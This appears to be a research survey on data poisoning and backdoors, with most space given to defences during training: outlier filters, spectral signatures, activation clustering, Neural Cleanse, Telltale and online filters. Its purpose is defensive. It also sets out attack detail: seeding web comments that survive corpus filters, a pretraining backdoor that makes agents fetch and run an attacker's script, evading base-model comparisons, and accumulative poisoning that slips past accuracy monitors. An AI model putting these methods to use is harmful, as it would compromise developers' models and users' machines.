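# Detecting data poisoning while a model is training

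## How poisoned data enters a training run

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters examples so that the resulting model misbehaves. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the first known case to 2006, when researchers used false network traffic to mislead a program that generates signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008, and researchers have since poisoned malware classifiers, image classifiers and language models.

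Defenders can look for poison in the stored data before training, in the finished model, or in the training run itself. A check during the run could stop the damage before the model is complete. The evidence such a check could observe depends on what happens in a single training step.

### One step of training

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Nearly all training uses some form of stochastic gradient descent. The training program draws a small group of examples, called a batch, and runs the model on each of them. A loss function scores every answer, with a higher score for a worse answer. The program then computes the gradient of the loss, which has one entry per parameter and gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew. Finally the program moves every parameter a small distance in the opposite direction. With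 θ_t for the parameters after t steps, B for the number of examples in the batch, ℓ_i for the loss on example i, and η for the learning rate (the size of the step), the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)$$

The batch loss is an average over examples, so its gradient is the average of the per-example gradients. The textbook chapter *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* gives the same identity for a whole dataset. Each per-example gradient determines how the parameters would change if the batch contained only that example. A poisoned example therefore affects the model in the same way as a clean one, by contributing its gradient to the average, and examples with larger gradients have more influence.

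Linear regression keeps the arithmetic short, and *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) writes out its update. Suppose a model with one parameter predicts y as θx, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient from one example is then (θx − y)x. Suppose also that the true relation is y = 2x, θ is currently 1, and the batch holds three clean examples, (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and one poisoned example, (2, −5). The per-example gradients are −1, −4, −9 and +14. Their average is zero, so θ stays at 1. Without the poisoned example, the average would be about −4.67, and a learning rate of 0.1 would move θ to about 1.47.

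A monitor that records only the batch gradient would log a zero here, as it would for a model that already fits its data. The separate gradients would show that one example's gradient cancels those of the other three. The average loss would also look suspicious in this case, but an attacker can choose poison with a much smaller loss. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used software library, the usual training procedure produces only the average gradient for the whole batch, and per-example gradients require a separate computation.

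Random batching also spreads poisoned examples thinly. If one example in a thousand is poisoned and a batch holds 512 examples, about 60% of batches contain no poisoned examples, and most of the others contain only one.

### What the attacker wants

The oldest attacks make the model perform worse. In a 2008 attack on a spam filter, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email. A filter trained on these messages learned to associate ordinary vocabulary with spam and blocked more genuine mail. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that the usual performance measures tend to reveal it because accuracy falls so far, but by then the developer has already trained the model.

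In targeted poisoning, an attacker wants a model to give the wrong answer on a few chosen inputs and behave normally on everything else. An attacker who controls the labels can do this easily. For example, labelling several photographs of one person with another person's name will teach a face-recognition model to misidentify the first person. In other systems, such as a malware database where anyone can submit a file but antivirus tools label it, the attacker doesn't control the labels. The attacker then has to alter the examples and leave their labels correct, which is called clean-label poisoning.

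A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In BadNets, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017, the attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to a class of the attacker's choice. The trained classifier assigns any image with the patch to that class but handles other images normally, so testing it on ordinary images does not reveal the backdoor. Researchers therefore report both a backdoored model's accuracy on clean inputs and its attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. To use a backdoor, the attacker needs access to the model's inputs after training as well as to the training data.

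### Who can insert data, and what the defender sees

Many models learn from a fixed corpus, which the developer collects before training and the training program reads one or more times. Anyone whose material is collected can insert poisoned data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists open datasets, web scraping and outside vendors as entry points. The defender has the stored data, the training code and the parameters at every step, but there are usually too many examples to inspect individually. Over several passes, a monitor can track how the loss on a given example changes, but in a single pass it encounters each example only once.

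Some models keep learning after release. Operators update a spam filter with newly received mail, or a chatbot with its conversations, so users of the service write its training data. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down in less than 24 hours because users had poisoned it. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift the classifier behind Gmail's filter. Someone also submitted many similar samples from one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware, and caused it to misclassify that family.

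Poisoned data can also come from sensors instead of users. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on new readings because normal readings change over time. NIST describes how an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector later misses a real attack. In all these systems, the defender sees only the current batch and whatever earlier data the operator has kept, and has no complete dataset to clean in advance. The attacker can also spread the poisoning over time. In accumulative poisoning, a series of individually mild batches prepares the model for one later batch that severely degrades its performance.

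In federated learning, many clients compute updates on private data and a server combines them. A client can poison its own data. It can also ignore its data and send a false update, which NIST classifies separately as model poisoning. The server receives the updates but not the training examples, so it cannot check the data directly. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, warn that even one compromised participant can bias the combined model. This is truer of some attacks than others. According to NIST, lowering overall accuracy usually takes a large share of the clients, and most backdoors fade unless the compromised clients take part regularly.

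### From a comment box to a training corpus

An attacker can poison a corpus scraped from the web without breaking into any system. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much text from public comment sections would reach the data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. The paper assumes an attacker who posts comments with automated browser tools, has no access to the developer's systems and does not know which pages a crawler will collect.

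The researchers took pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive used to build many training corpora, and found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. They then replaced comments in the archived copies with planted question-and-answer pairs of about 38 words. A standard tool for extracting plain text kept 71.9% of these pairs. The last stage was filtering, using the filters of Dolma 3, an openly documented corpus. Rules on features such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, language filters passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained, leaving 5.5%. Multiplying the rates for the three stages (3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%) gives about 0.13% of pages, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

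Very little of this loss is due to the poison. The filters score whole pages, so they keep or remove a short comment along with the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters at a similar rate, 7.2%.

Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% exceeds Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. This comparison assumes an attacker tries every page in the crawl. A better guide to the risk is a smaller attack that places 250 poisoned documents, the number an earlier study found sufficient for a backdoor. The attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which automated posting can manage. The true figure may well be higher, because the 3.4% includes pages that accept comments only from registered users. In a separate count by the same researchers, about 23% of pages with comments had forms that required no account. An attacker limited to those pages would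 need more than 800,000 attempts, and sites that block automated posting would raise that number further.

The estimate has other weaknesses. The researchers did not post on live websites, to avoid harming them, but comments went through without a login on their own test installation of WordPress, the most common platform. They also tested only one set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. Some developers have a language model rephrase scraped pages before training, which damages backdoors in particular. In one test, 65.3% of planted opinions survived rephrasing, but only 6.7% of trigger strings did.

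Planted comments that reach the corpus do change the model. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data with added text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. In the largest model, poison amounting to 0.001% of the tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) raised the share of test pairs in which the model preferred the favoured company from 52.5% to 63.7%. Instruction tuning, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, removed most of the effect, leaving a gap of 2.3 percentage points. Getting text into the corpus seems realistic for a patient attacker, but it is less certain how much of the text's influence reaches the finished assistant, at least for opinions of this kind.

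### When defences act

Graf and colleagues suggest that, before training, developers strip comments from pages or filter them separately, and flag pages with open forms. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, groups defences by whether they apply before, during or after training. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) adds defences that check a model's inputs and outputs while it is in use.

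| Stage | What the defender holds | Typical action |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The dataset and the planned training set-up | Remove suspicious examples |
| During training | The data, the training code and the parameters at every step | Limit the effect of suspicious examples, or raise an alarm |
| After training | The finished model, sometimes with a small clean dataset | Look for a backdoor and remove it |
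| At use | The inputs and the model's outputs | Reject inputs that seem to contain a trigger |

Different people are often responsible for different stages. In the threat model for language models in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender during training is the party that trains the model, while the defender after training has only received it. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed act after training, and 33% act during it. Less than 5% act before training or combine stages.

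The 33% figure overstates how many methods could raise an alarm in time, because Abad and colleagues include any defence that controls the training procedure, including some that make training more robust without deciding whether the data contain poison. Defences also differ in how much they can examine before they decide. An offline defence works on a stored dataset or a finished model, which it can examine as many times as needed. A post-hoc defence is an offline defence that runs after training has ended. Online detection decides during training whether the current data are poisoned, using only the data and signals available up to that moment.

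Abad and colleagues use "online" more broadly, for any defence that works while a system is running, including a filter on a deployed model's inputs. In the narrower sense, a method that must read the whole corpus several times before it can rank the examples is offline, even if its code runs inside the training program.

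## Why most defences work on a finished dataset or a finished model

Most published methods for finding poisoned examples start only when the dataset is complete or the model is trained, because of what they calculate and the inputs they need. Several of the best-known methods date from 2018 and 2019, when researchers tested defences on small classifiers. Those results are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the calculations. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies one of them to models of program code.

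### Comparing new data with trusted data

Some poison is easy to find because it looks unlike genuine data. An attacker who wants to lower a model's accuracy can optimise a poisoned example by repeatedly calculating which small change to it would raise the model's error most, then making that change. With a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results, this tends to push the example far from the genuine data. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) built a filter that detects these outliers.

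The defender first checks a small set of examples, which are then treated as trusted, and splits it by class. Every new example gets an outlier score, such as its distance to the fifth-nearest trusted example of the same class. The defender sets a threshold above the scores of, say, 99% of the trusted examples and discards any new example that exceeds it. In a test on spam filtering, poison equal to 20% of the training set raised the classifier's error from 11.2% to 19.5%. With the filter, the error was 11.4% at every level of poisoning, which suggests that the filter removed all the poison. In a test on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the same amount of poison raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%, and a stricter threshold brought it down to 7.9%. The filter was much weaker against label flipping, in which the attacker changes only the labels, because a genuine email with the wrong label still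 looks like a genuine email.

This filter needs labels and trusted examples but no trained model, and it scores each example separately, so it could run on a stream of incoming data. Paudice and colleagues had in mind systems that operators retrain from time to time. The filter's main limitation is that it catches only poison that looks unusual before training. The trusted examples must also stay representative as genuine data change.

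The Conformal Separability Test also relies on a clean reference. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, introduced it with a proof that a successful attack is always detectable. The test starts from a non-conformity score A, which measures how badly an example fits a dataset. One possible score is the distance to the average example with the same label. For a new example z and n existing examples, the p-value is the share of all n + 1 examples that fit at least as badly as z:

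$$p(z) = \frac{|\{i : A(z_i) \ge A(z)\}|}{n+1}$$

The prediction set at level ε contains every example with a p-value above ε. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, a new example falls into this set with probability at least 1 − ε.

The defender compares two datasets by calculating a prediction set from each, at levels ε and γ. If the datasets are independent and each is exchangeable, a new example has at least a (1 − ε)(1 − γ) probability of falling into both sets, or 81% when both levels are 0.1. If the observed rate is clearly lower, one of the assumptions is false, and Esfandiari and colleagues prove that an effective attack must break them.

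The test is guaranteed only to do better than guessing, but this guarantee holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The test runs in polynomial time, whereas an earlier method with a guarantee could take exponential time. In experiments on traffic signs, its false-negative rate was 1.2% higher than that of the best existing method, and its false-positive rate was 0.4% lower. The proof covers classification data and attacks that alter existing examples, and it assumes that the source of the data was clean at some point.

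This test requires exchangeability, which is a serious obstacle to using it during training. A data stream that changes over time is not exchangeable even when it is clean, so the test could flag drift as poisoning. Scoring examples with the model being trained is also a problem, because stochastic gradient descent makes the scores depend on the order of the examples unless training has fully converged. The usual way to avoid this dependence is to calculate the scores with a model trained beforehand on separate data.

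### Using what a trained network has learned

A backdoor trigger may change only a few pixels, which hardly affects an image's distance from other images. But a network trained on the poisoned data responds strongly to those pixels because they predict the attacker's label well. Two methods from 2018 therefore examine the network's internal features instead of the raw data.

Spectral signatures are traces that poisoned examples leave in these features. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, first train a network on all the data, including any poison. For each class, they record the feature vector R(x_i) of every example in one of the later layers and subtract the class average R̄. They then find the direction v along which the resulting vectors vary most, which is their top singular vector. The outlier score of each example is its squared distance from the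 average along that direction:

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender sets an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, removes 1.5 times that limit from each class, starting with the highest-scoring examples, and trains a new network from scratch.

The method works when the average feature vector of the poisoned examples lies far from that of the clean ones. The data then spread out along the line between the two averages, and v points roughly along that line. In the proof by Tran and colleagues, the squared distance between the averages has to be at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is a limit on the variance within each group and ε is the poisoned share of the class. The distance therefore has to be about 11σ when the share is 5%, and about 77σ when it is 0.1%. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, but the required distance grows as the poisoned share shrinks.

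The experiments used CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The researchers added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark, to one class. In the main results, the backdoored networks gave the attacker's answer on 74% to nearly 100% of triggered images. After removal and retraining, this rate was within about one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The same calculation on raw pixels did not work.

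This procedure never determines whether a dataset contains poison, so it cannot warn a defender of an attack. With the limit set at 250, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, so it discards at least 3,500 clean images, although accuracy hardly changed in these experiments.

Activation clustering comes closer to identifying which examples are poisoned. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues also train a network on the untrusted data and record the activations (outputs) of its last hidden layer. They compress each example's activations to ten numbers, then split each class into two groups using k-means, a standard clustering method. K-means produces two groups even from clean data, so the defender needs another test to decide whether one of them is poison.

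The most reliable test was to train another network without the suspicious group and then use it to classify the removed examples. For example, a network trained without the stop signs labelled as speed limits will usually classify them as stop signs. Tests that needed less computation compared the sizes of the groups or measured how clearly they separated. Neither was fully reliable, because clean classes sometimes split 70 to 30 and the separation scores of poisoned and clean classes overlapped.

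On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the clustering step sorted nearly 100% of examples correctly when 10% of the data were poisoned, compared with 58.6% when the same clustering was applied to raw images. The method needs no trusted examples, but in these tests poison made up 10% to 33% of the affected class. Subtler attacks soon exposed weaknesses in both methods. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clustering cannot separate the features well when the trigger on CIFAR-10 images is a single pixel. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral method on a class of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The method flagged 135 images, but in most of the tests none of those were poisoned.

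### Reconstructing the trigger

Someone who downloads a model often has no access to its training data. Neural Cleanse, a method by Wang, Yao and colleagues, needs only the finished classifier and some inputs to try on it. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes how it works. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest change to images from all other classes that makes the model assign them to that class. This change is normally large, but a backdoor provides a shortcut, so the change for the attacker's class should be unusually small.

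To decide what counts as unusual, the defender calculates an anomaly index from the size s_k of the change for each class k:

$$a_k = \frac{|s_k - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{median}_j\,|s_j - \mathrm{median}(s)|}$$

Suppose the sizes for ten classes are 30, 80, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The median is 100 and the median deviation from it is 10, so the class with size 30 has an index of 70/14.83, or about 4.7. No other class has an index above 1.4. The usual threshold is 2, so the defender concludes that the model has a backdoor and that the first class is its target.

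The reasoning fails if the real trigger is large, and *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) reports that the method becomes less effective as triggers get larger. The method can also miss other kinds of backdoor. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), it did not find the real trigger for any attacked class. The search also has to run once for every class, which is easy with ten classes but takes a lot of computation with thousands.

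### Recording the run and judging afterwards

*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) presents Telltale, a defence that collects evidence during training. The training program records the loss on every example in every epoch (one pass through the dataset), which gives a loss curve for each example. Clean and poisoned examples have different curves because the network is learning two tasks, the intended one and the backdoor.

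Simple rules about these loss curves do not work. Poisoned examples have a lower loss than clean ones if the backdoor responds to the trigger in any image, but often a higher loss if it responds only in images from one class. With Narcissus, a clean-label attack, their loss is always higher. Gao and colleagues therefore discard the part of each curve before the network converges and compress the rest with a small neural network. They then apply a Fourier transform, which describes a curve by the frequencies it contains. Finally, they group the examples with a clustering method that does not fix the number of groups in advance, so a clean dataset can form a single group.

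In tests with four types of trigger on CIFAR-10, Telltale found between 97.2% and 99.9% of the poisoned examples and flagged no more than 0.23% of the clean ones. It needed no trusted data and also worked on audio, text and regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class.

However, Telltale would come too late to serve as an early warning. Training lasted 120 epochs, and the part of the curves that the method used began between epochs 87 and 96. By then the network had nearly converged and had probably learned the backdoor. The method also needs many passes over the same data, so it can't be used for language models that read each document only once. These limits don't matter to the companies that Gao and colleagues have in mind, which collect data to sell to many developers and want to clean each dataset once, before selling it.

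### Why these methods wait

The requirements of the six methods explain much of the preference for working offline.

| Method | What it examines | Trained model | Labels | Clean examples | Repeated work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier filter | One new example at a time | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Spectral signatures | All examples of each class | Yes | Yes | No, but a limit on the amount of poison | A second full training run |
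| Activation clustering | All examples of each class | Yes | Yes | No | A further model for the most reliable check |
| Neural Cleanse | The finished classifier | Yes | Only the list of classes | Some inputs | One search per class |
| Conformal test | Two whole datasets | Usually | Yes | Yes, from a source that was once clean | A prediction set for each dataset |
| Telltale | The loss on every example in every epoch | Yes, trained past convergence | Only for calculating the loss | No | Many passes over the data |

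Several methods compare an example with the rest of its class, but a single batch usually contains too few examples of that class to do this well. With 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, a batch of 512 contains about 54 images with the attacker's label, of which two or three are poisoned. If each feature vector has hundreds of entries, the main direction of variation among 54 vectors will largely reflect chance. The proof for spectral signatures requires more examples as the number of features grows or the share of poisoned examples falls. A monitor could collect features over many batches, but the network changes at every step, so features from different stages of training are not directly comparable.

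The learned features also take time to develop. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both failed or did poorly on raw data but worked on learned features, because the network had learned to respond to the trigger. Early in training there may be nothing to measure, and later the backdoor may already work. Tran et al. and Chen et al. examined only trained networks, so their results do not show whether there is a useful period in between.

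A defender working offline can examine the same data more than once. Chen and colleagues made a mosaic of the images in each suspicious group, and one mosaic showed at a glance that images labelled as speed limits were stop signs with a sticky note. For film reviews, they listed the most common topics in each group, and the attacker's trigger word appeared among them. A defender with stored data can also change the threshold or train another model to check a suspicion. During training, each extra check either delays the next step or requires additional hardware. Methods that measure every example during training, such as GradSentry, therefore have to keep the added computation small.

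Research practice also favours defences that work on a finished dataset or model. Most experiments on these defences use fixed datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, and researchers report the share of poisoned examples found, the share of clean examples wrongly flagged, and the attack success rate after retraining. These measures do not reflect how early an attack is detected. A method that needed only half of the poisoned examples to detect an attack after 1,000 training steps would score worse than one that found all of them after training.

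### What waiting costs

A defender who finds poison after training still has to repair the model. Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned digits their correct labels and continued training on them for 14 epochs, whereas training from scratch took 80. The spectral signatures defence requires complete retraining, which takes little compute for a CIFAR-10 model but a great deal for a language model. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint would save some of that work, but only if the developer knows when the poison entered training.

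A model that keeps learning after release may never have a finished version to examine. An operator can inspect the model at intervals, but users are exposed to any poisoned behaviour until the next inspection. An outlier filter avoids this delay because it checks new data as they arrive, but it catches only poison that looks unusual.

A defender who has only the finished model also has to find the backdoor without knowing its trigger. Recent work on language models shows that ordinary tests help little with this.

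### A backdoor that ordinary tests miss

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in language-model agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. When the trigger appears, the agent downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so the backdoor gives lasting access to the machine.

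The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiments, 0.1% of the text was poison. The most effective poisoned documents used ordinary prose to state the rule connecting the trigger to the command, for example in a note about a software change. One trigger was a string of unusual characters, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on that company's computers. The models then went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, all on clean data.

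Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each triggered prompt and counted a success if at least one contained the malicious command, so the success rate for a single attempt would be lower. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the attack success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the unusual string, the final rate was only 10.5%. The final rate for the file-path trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%.

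Ordinary testing did not reveal the backdoor. On a standard set of command-line requests, the poisoned models never produced the malicious command after any of the clean training stages. On versions of the attack prompts without the trigger, they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. Their capabilities also matched those of unpoisoned models. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% without poison.

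Even tests with the right trigger would have revealed little during pretraining. The attack success rate was low at the end of that stage because the model had not yet learned the conversation format that agents use. The rate rose during fine-tuning, but all the fine-tuning data were clean, so a monitor that inspected them would have found nothing wrong.

At 0.1%, the poison came to 100 million tokens, or roughly two million comments of the length Graf and colleagues used in their study of web comments. However, the attack still had some success on the largest model at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues assumed that the poisoned documents reach the corpus, and their largest model is small by current standards. Larger models were more vulnerable in every configuration they tested, so there is no obvious reason to expect size to protect a model.

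### Scanning a finished language model

The older methods do not transfer easily to language models. Spectral signatures and activation clustering sort examples by class, but pretraining text has no classes. Trigger reconstruction would have to search a vocabulary that often exceeds 32,000 tokens. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the full search by getting the model to reproduce its own poisoned training data.

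The scanner gives the model only the formatting that comes just before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how the model selects words. Backdoored models often respond with complete poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then tests each string that recurs in these outputs as a possible trigger. It checks whether the model processes the string largely separately from the rest of the prompt, and whether the output becomes more predictable and differs sharply from normal. A string often doesn't have to match the trigger exactly to activate the backdoor. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

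Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered working triggers from a range of models without training them further or knowing what the backdoor did. But they assume that the model learned the backdoor during supervised fine-tuning. In the attack by Hu and colleagues, fine-tuning on clean data came after the poisoning, so the prompts Bullwinkel and colleagues used might well bring out clean examples instead of poisoned ones.

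Another approach is to compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several ways of turning the difference into a ranked list of tokens. The best method used the difference in parameters and placed a word naming the hidden behaviour among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. This scoring requires knowing the word in advance, so a real auditor, who would not know it, would have to recognise it in the list.

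Attackers can evade each type of comparison with the base model. Petrowitsch and colleagues defeated comparisons of outputs or internal activations by training the backdoored model to match the base model on clean inputs. They defeated comparisons of parameters by rearranging the network's hidden units or by training only certain layers. They found no single method that resisted both forms of evasion.

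These comparisons also need a clean base model. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the base model contains the backdoor too, and subtracting it from the finished model could remove the evidence. An early checkpoint may not be a clean reference either. Hu and colleagues scattered their poison throughout the corpus, so even an early checkpoint would have learned from some of it.

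## Attacks that use the order and timing of training data

Hu and colleagues placed their poison before training began, so they could not choose when the model would read each document or adapt later documents to what the model had already learned. An attacker who supplies data during training can often do both. This attacker may be able to inspect the current parameters, or at least see the model's answers, and can wait until poison will do the most damage. The attacker can also spread the attack over many steps so that each one looks harmless.

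### Choosing when to poison

When a developer trains a simple classifier on a stored dataset until the loss reaches its minimum, the order of the examples does not affect the result. In online learning, however, the model takes one step on each example as it arrives. A poisoned example changes the parameters used to calculate every later gradient, and later clean examples may undo its effect, so the damage depends on where in the stream the poison appears.

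Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, defined two objectives for such an attacker. Write w_t for the classifier's parameters after t steps, T for the length of the stream, and f(w) for the error rate of a classifier with parameters w. A semi-online attacker wants to maximise f(w_T), the error of the final classifier. This suits a model that an operator trains on a stream and then releases. A fully-online attacker wants to maximise the total error over the whole run:

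$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(w_t)$$

This second objective suits a model in constant use, such as one that predicts share prices. In both cases the attacker knows the entire stream, including future examples, and can alter at most K examples in it. The altered values must stay within a fixed range, which rules out attacks that use enormous inputs.

The experiments used linear classifiers and streams of 400 examples, with a learning rate that was constant, proportional to 1/√t, or proportional to 1/t. By the last example, the learning rate was 20 times smaller than at the start under the 1/√t schedule and 400 times smaller under the 1/t schedule.

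The learning rate schedule largely determined when the attackers altered the data. If the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, semi-online attackers mostly altered examples near the end of the stream, which left little clean data afterward to undo their effect. Fully online attackers tended to start early, though on some datasets they spread their changes more evenly. If the learning rate fell quickly, both kinds of attacker concentrated on the beginning, because later examples barely changed the model.

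Attackers who took the order of the data into account did more damage than those who ignored it on every dataset except a simple synthetic one. Training was most vulnerable when the learning rate fell quickly, and the final classifier was easier to attack than the run as a whole. Wang and Chaudhuri suspect that a classifier is at risk whenever it depends heavily on a few examples. They suggest averaging the parameters over the second half of the steps so far, but did not test this.

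Most attackers can't realistically have full knowledge of future data, so these results are closer to a worst case. They still suggest that the first steps of training and the last steps before release are among those a monitor should check most closely. The first steps are harder to monitor because there is little earlier data for comparison.

### When a filter can stop the attack

In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) asked which simple filters can protect an online learner. Their learner is a logistic regression classifier that skips any example outside a permitted region. The attacker knows the region and wants to move the classifier's parameters to a chosen target.

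With logistic loss, an example with features x and label y (either +1 or −1) moves the parameters in the direction yx. The attacker therefore needs permitted examples for which yx points from the current parameters towards the target. If such examples are permitted at every size down to zero, the attacker is in what Wang and colleagues call the easy regime. A simple attack then gets within a distance ε of the target using a number of examples that grows only with log(1/ε), so each tenfold reduction in ε takes the same number of additional examples. In the hard regime, no mixture of permitted examples points towards the target, and the attacker fails however many examples the stream contains. Between these regimes, the outcome varies from case to case.

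The paper analyses four filters. The weakest accepts any example whose feature vector is shorter than a set length, and it always leaves the attacker in the easy regime. Another has a trusted annotator label every example, and it can leave the attacker in either regime, depending on the labels and the target. The other two use the average of each class, calculated from clean data that the attacker cannot change. One accepts examples close to the average for their label, and the other, the slab defence, measures closeness only along the line joining the two averages.

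With a single feature, these last two filters work in the same way, and the threshold determines whether an attacker can lower the classifier's one parameter. Suppose the class averages are +2 and −2, and the filter accepts examples within 1 of the average for their label. Accepted positive examples lie between 1 and 3, and accepted negative ones between −3 and −1. In both cases yx is positive, so every update raises the parameter, and an attacker cannot make it negative. If the filter accepts examples within 2.5 of the average, an example at −0.5 with a positive label passes and lowers the parameter.

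The slab defence was the strongest of the three filters tested on tumour records, images and film reviews. It could stay in the hard regime while accepting 70% to 80% of clean examples. The researchers did not test the labelling filter because they had no suitable annotator. The predicted boundaries between the regimes only roughly matched the experiments.

Wang and colleagues also considered a more realistic attacker, who sees only past data and can insert examples only at fixed positions. The attack's success then depends on whether the model learns from clean data faster than poison misleads it. They proved this for two invented tasks, both with the weakest filter and one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. When a single clean example contains everything there is to learn, the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of clean examples. When there are 10,000 features and each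 clean example gives information about only one, the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

Real data followed the same pattern. When 10% of the stream was poison, error rates were lowest on the tumour records, which have nine features, and highest on the film reviews. On the reviews, attackers who faced a weak filter caused more errors than the number of examples they inserted. The best thresholds usually let through 70% or 90% of the stream, because stricter ones removed enough clean data to slow learning.

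Like Paudice and colleagues' outlier filter, these filters can check a stream as it arrives but may become outdated as genuine data drift. The experiments used only linear classifiers. Defenders also can't tell from the filters whether an attack is under way, because the filters discard both clean and poisoned examples.

### Letting the current model judge new data

A filter can adapt to a changing data stream if it uses the current model instead of fixed averages. Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González tested such a filter in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (2019). It skips a new example if the current model gives the example's label a probability below 0.1.

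The attacker wanted a classifier of handwritten digits to confuse 6 with 9. When 10% of the data was poisoned, the error rate between these two digits rose from 12% to 25%. The overall error rate changed much less because the other eight digits were unaffected. The filter completely cancelled the attack and did no harm when there was no attacker.

The filter works only after the model has become fairly accurate, and a higher threshold would also reject genuine examples of a new kind. The experiment was preliminary, and the attacker did not try to get past the filter. Collinge and colleagues expected such filters to lead attackers to use subtler and more persistent methods.

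Collinge and colleagues also tested a way to limit damage without rejecting any training data. Two classifiers learn from the same stream, one with a learning rate 1,000 times higher than the other, and their combined output gives more weight to whichever does better on 200 clean examples. Before an attack, the fast classifier had 92% of the weight. During the attack, the slow one gradually took over, which reduced the error. A sudden shift in this weighting might also serve as a warning, although the researchers did not use it as one.

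### Accumulative poisoning

An operator who monitors accuracy during training can usually catch an attacker who lowers it a little with every batch. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes accumulative poisoning, an attack designed so that the preparatory batches barely change accuracy before a final trigger batch ruins the model.

The effect of one training step on accuracy depends on two gradients. Let g_val be the gradient of the loss on a set of validation examples, which the model does not train on, and g_batch the gradient on the next training batch. For a small learning rate η, the validation loss after the step is approximately

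$$L_{\text{val}}(\theta_{t+1}) \approx L_{\text{val}}(\theta_t) - \eta \; g_{\text{val}} \cdot g_{\text{batch}}$$

In ordinary training the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, so their product is positive and the loss falls. The attacker wants the product to be strongly negative for the trigger batch. Changing only that batch has a limited effect, but both gradients also depend on the current parameters, which the attacker can influence through earlier batches.

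The preparatory batches must therefore move the parameters to a point where a step on the trigger batch will greatly increase the validation loss, while keeping the current validation loss within a set tolerance. To stay within that tolerance, each preparatory update has to achieve much of the improvement that a clean update would. The trigger batch can be entirely clean. Unlike a backdoor, the attack does its damage during training, so the attacker needs no access to the model's inputs afterwards.

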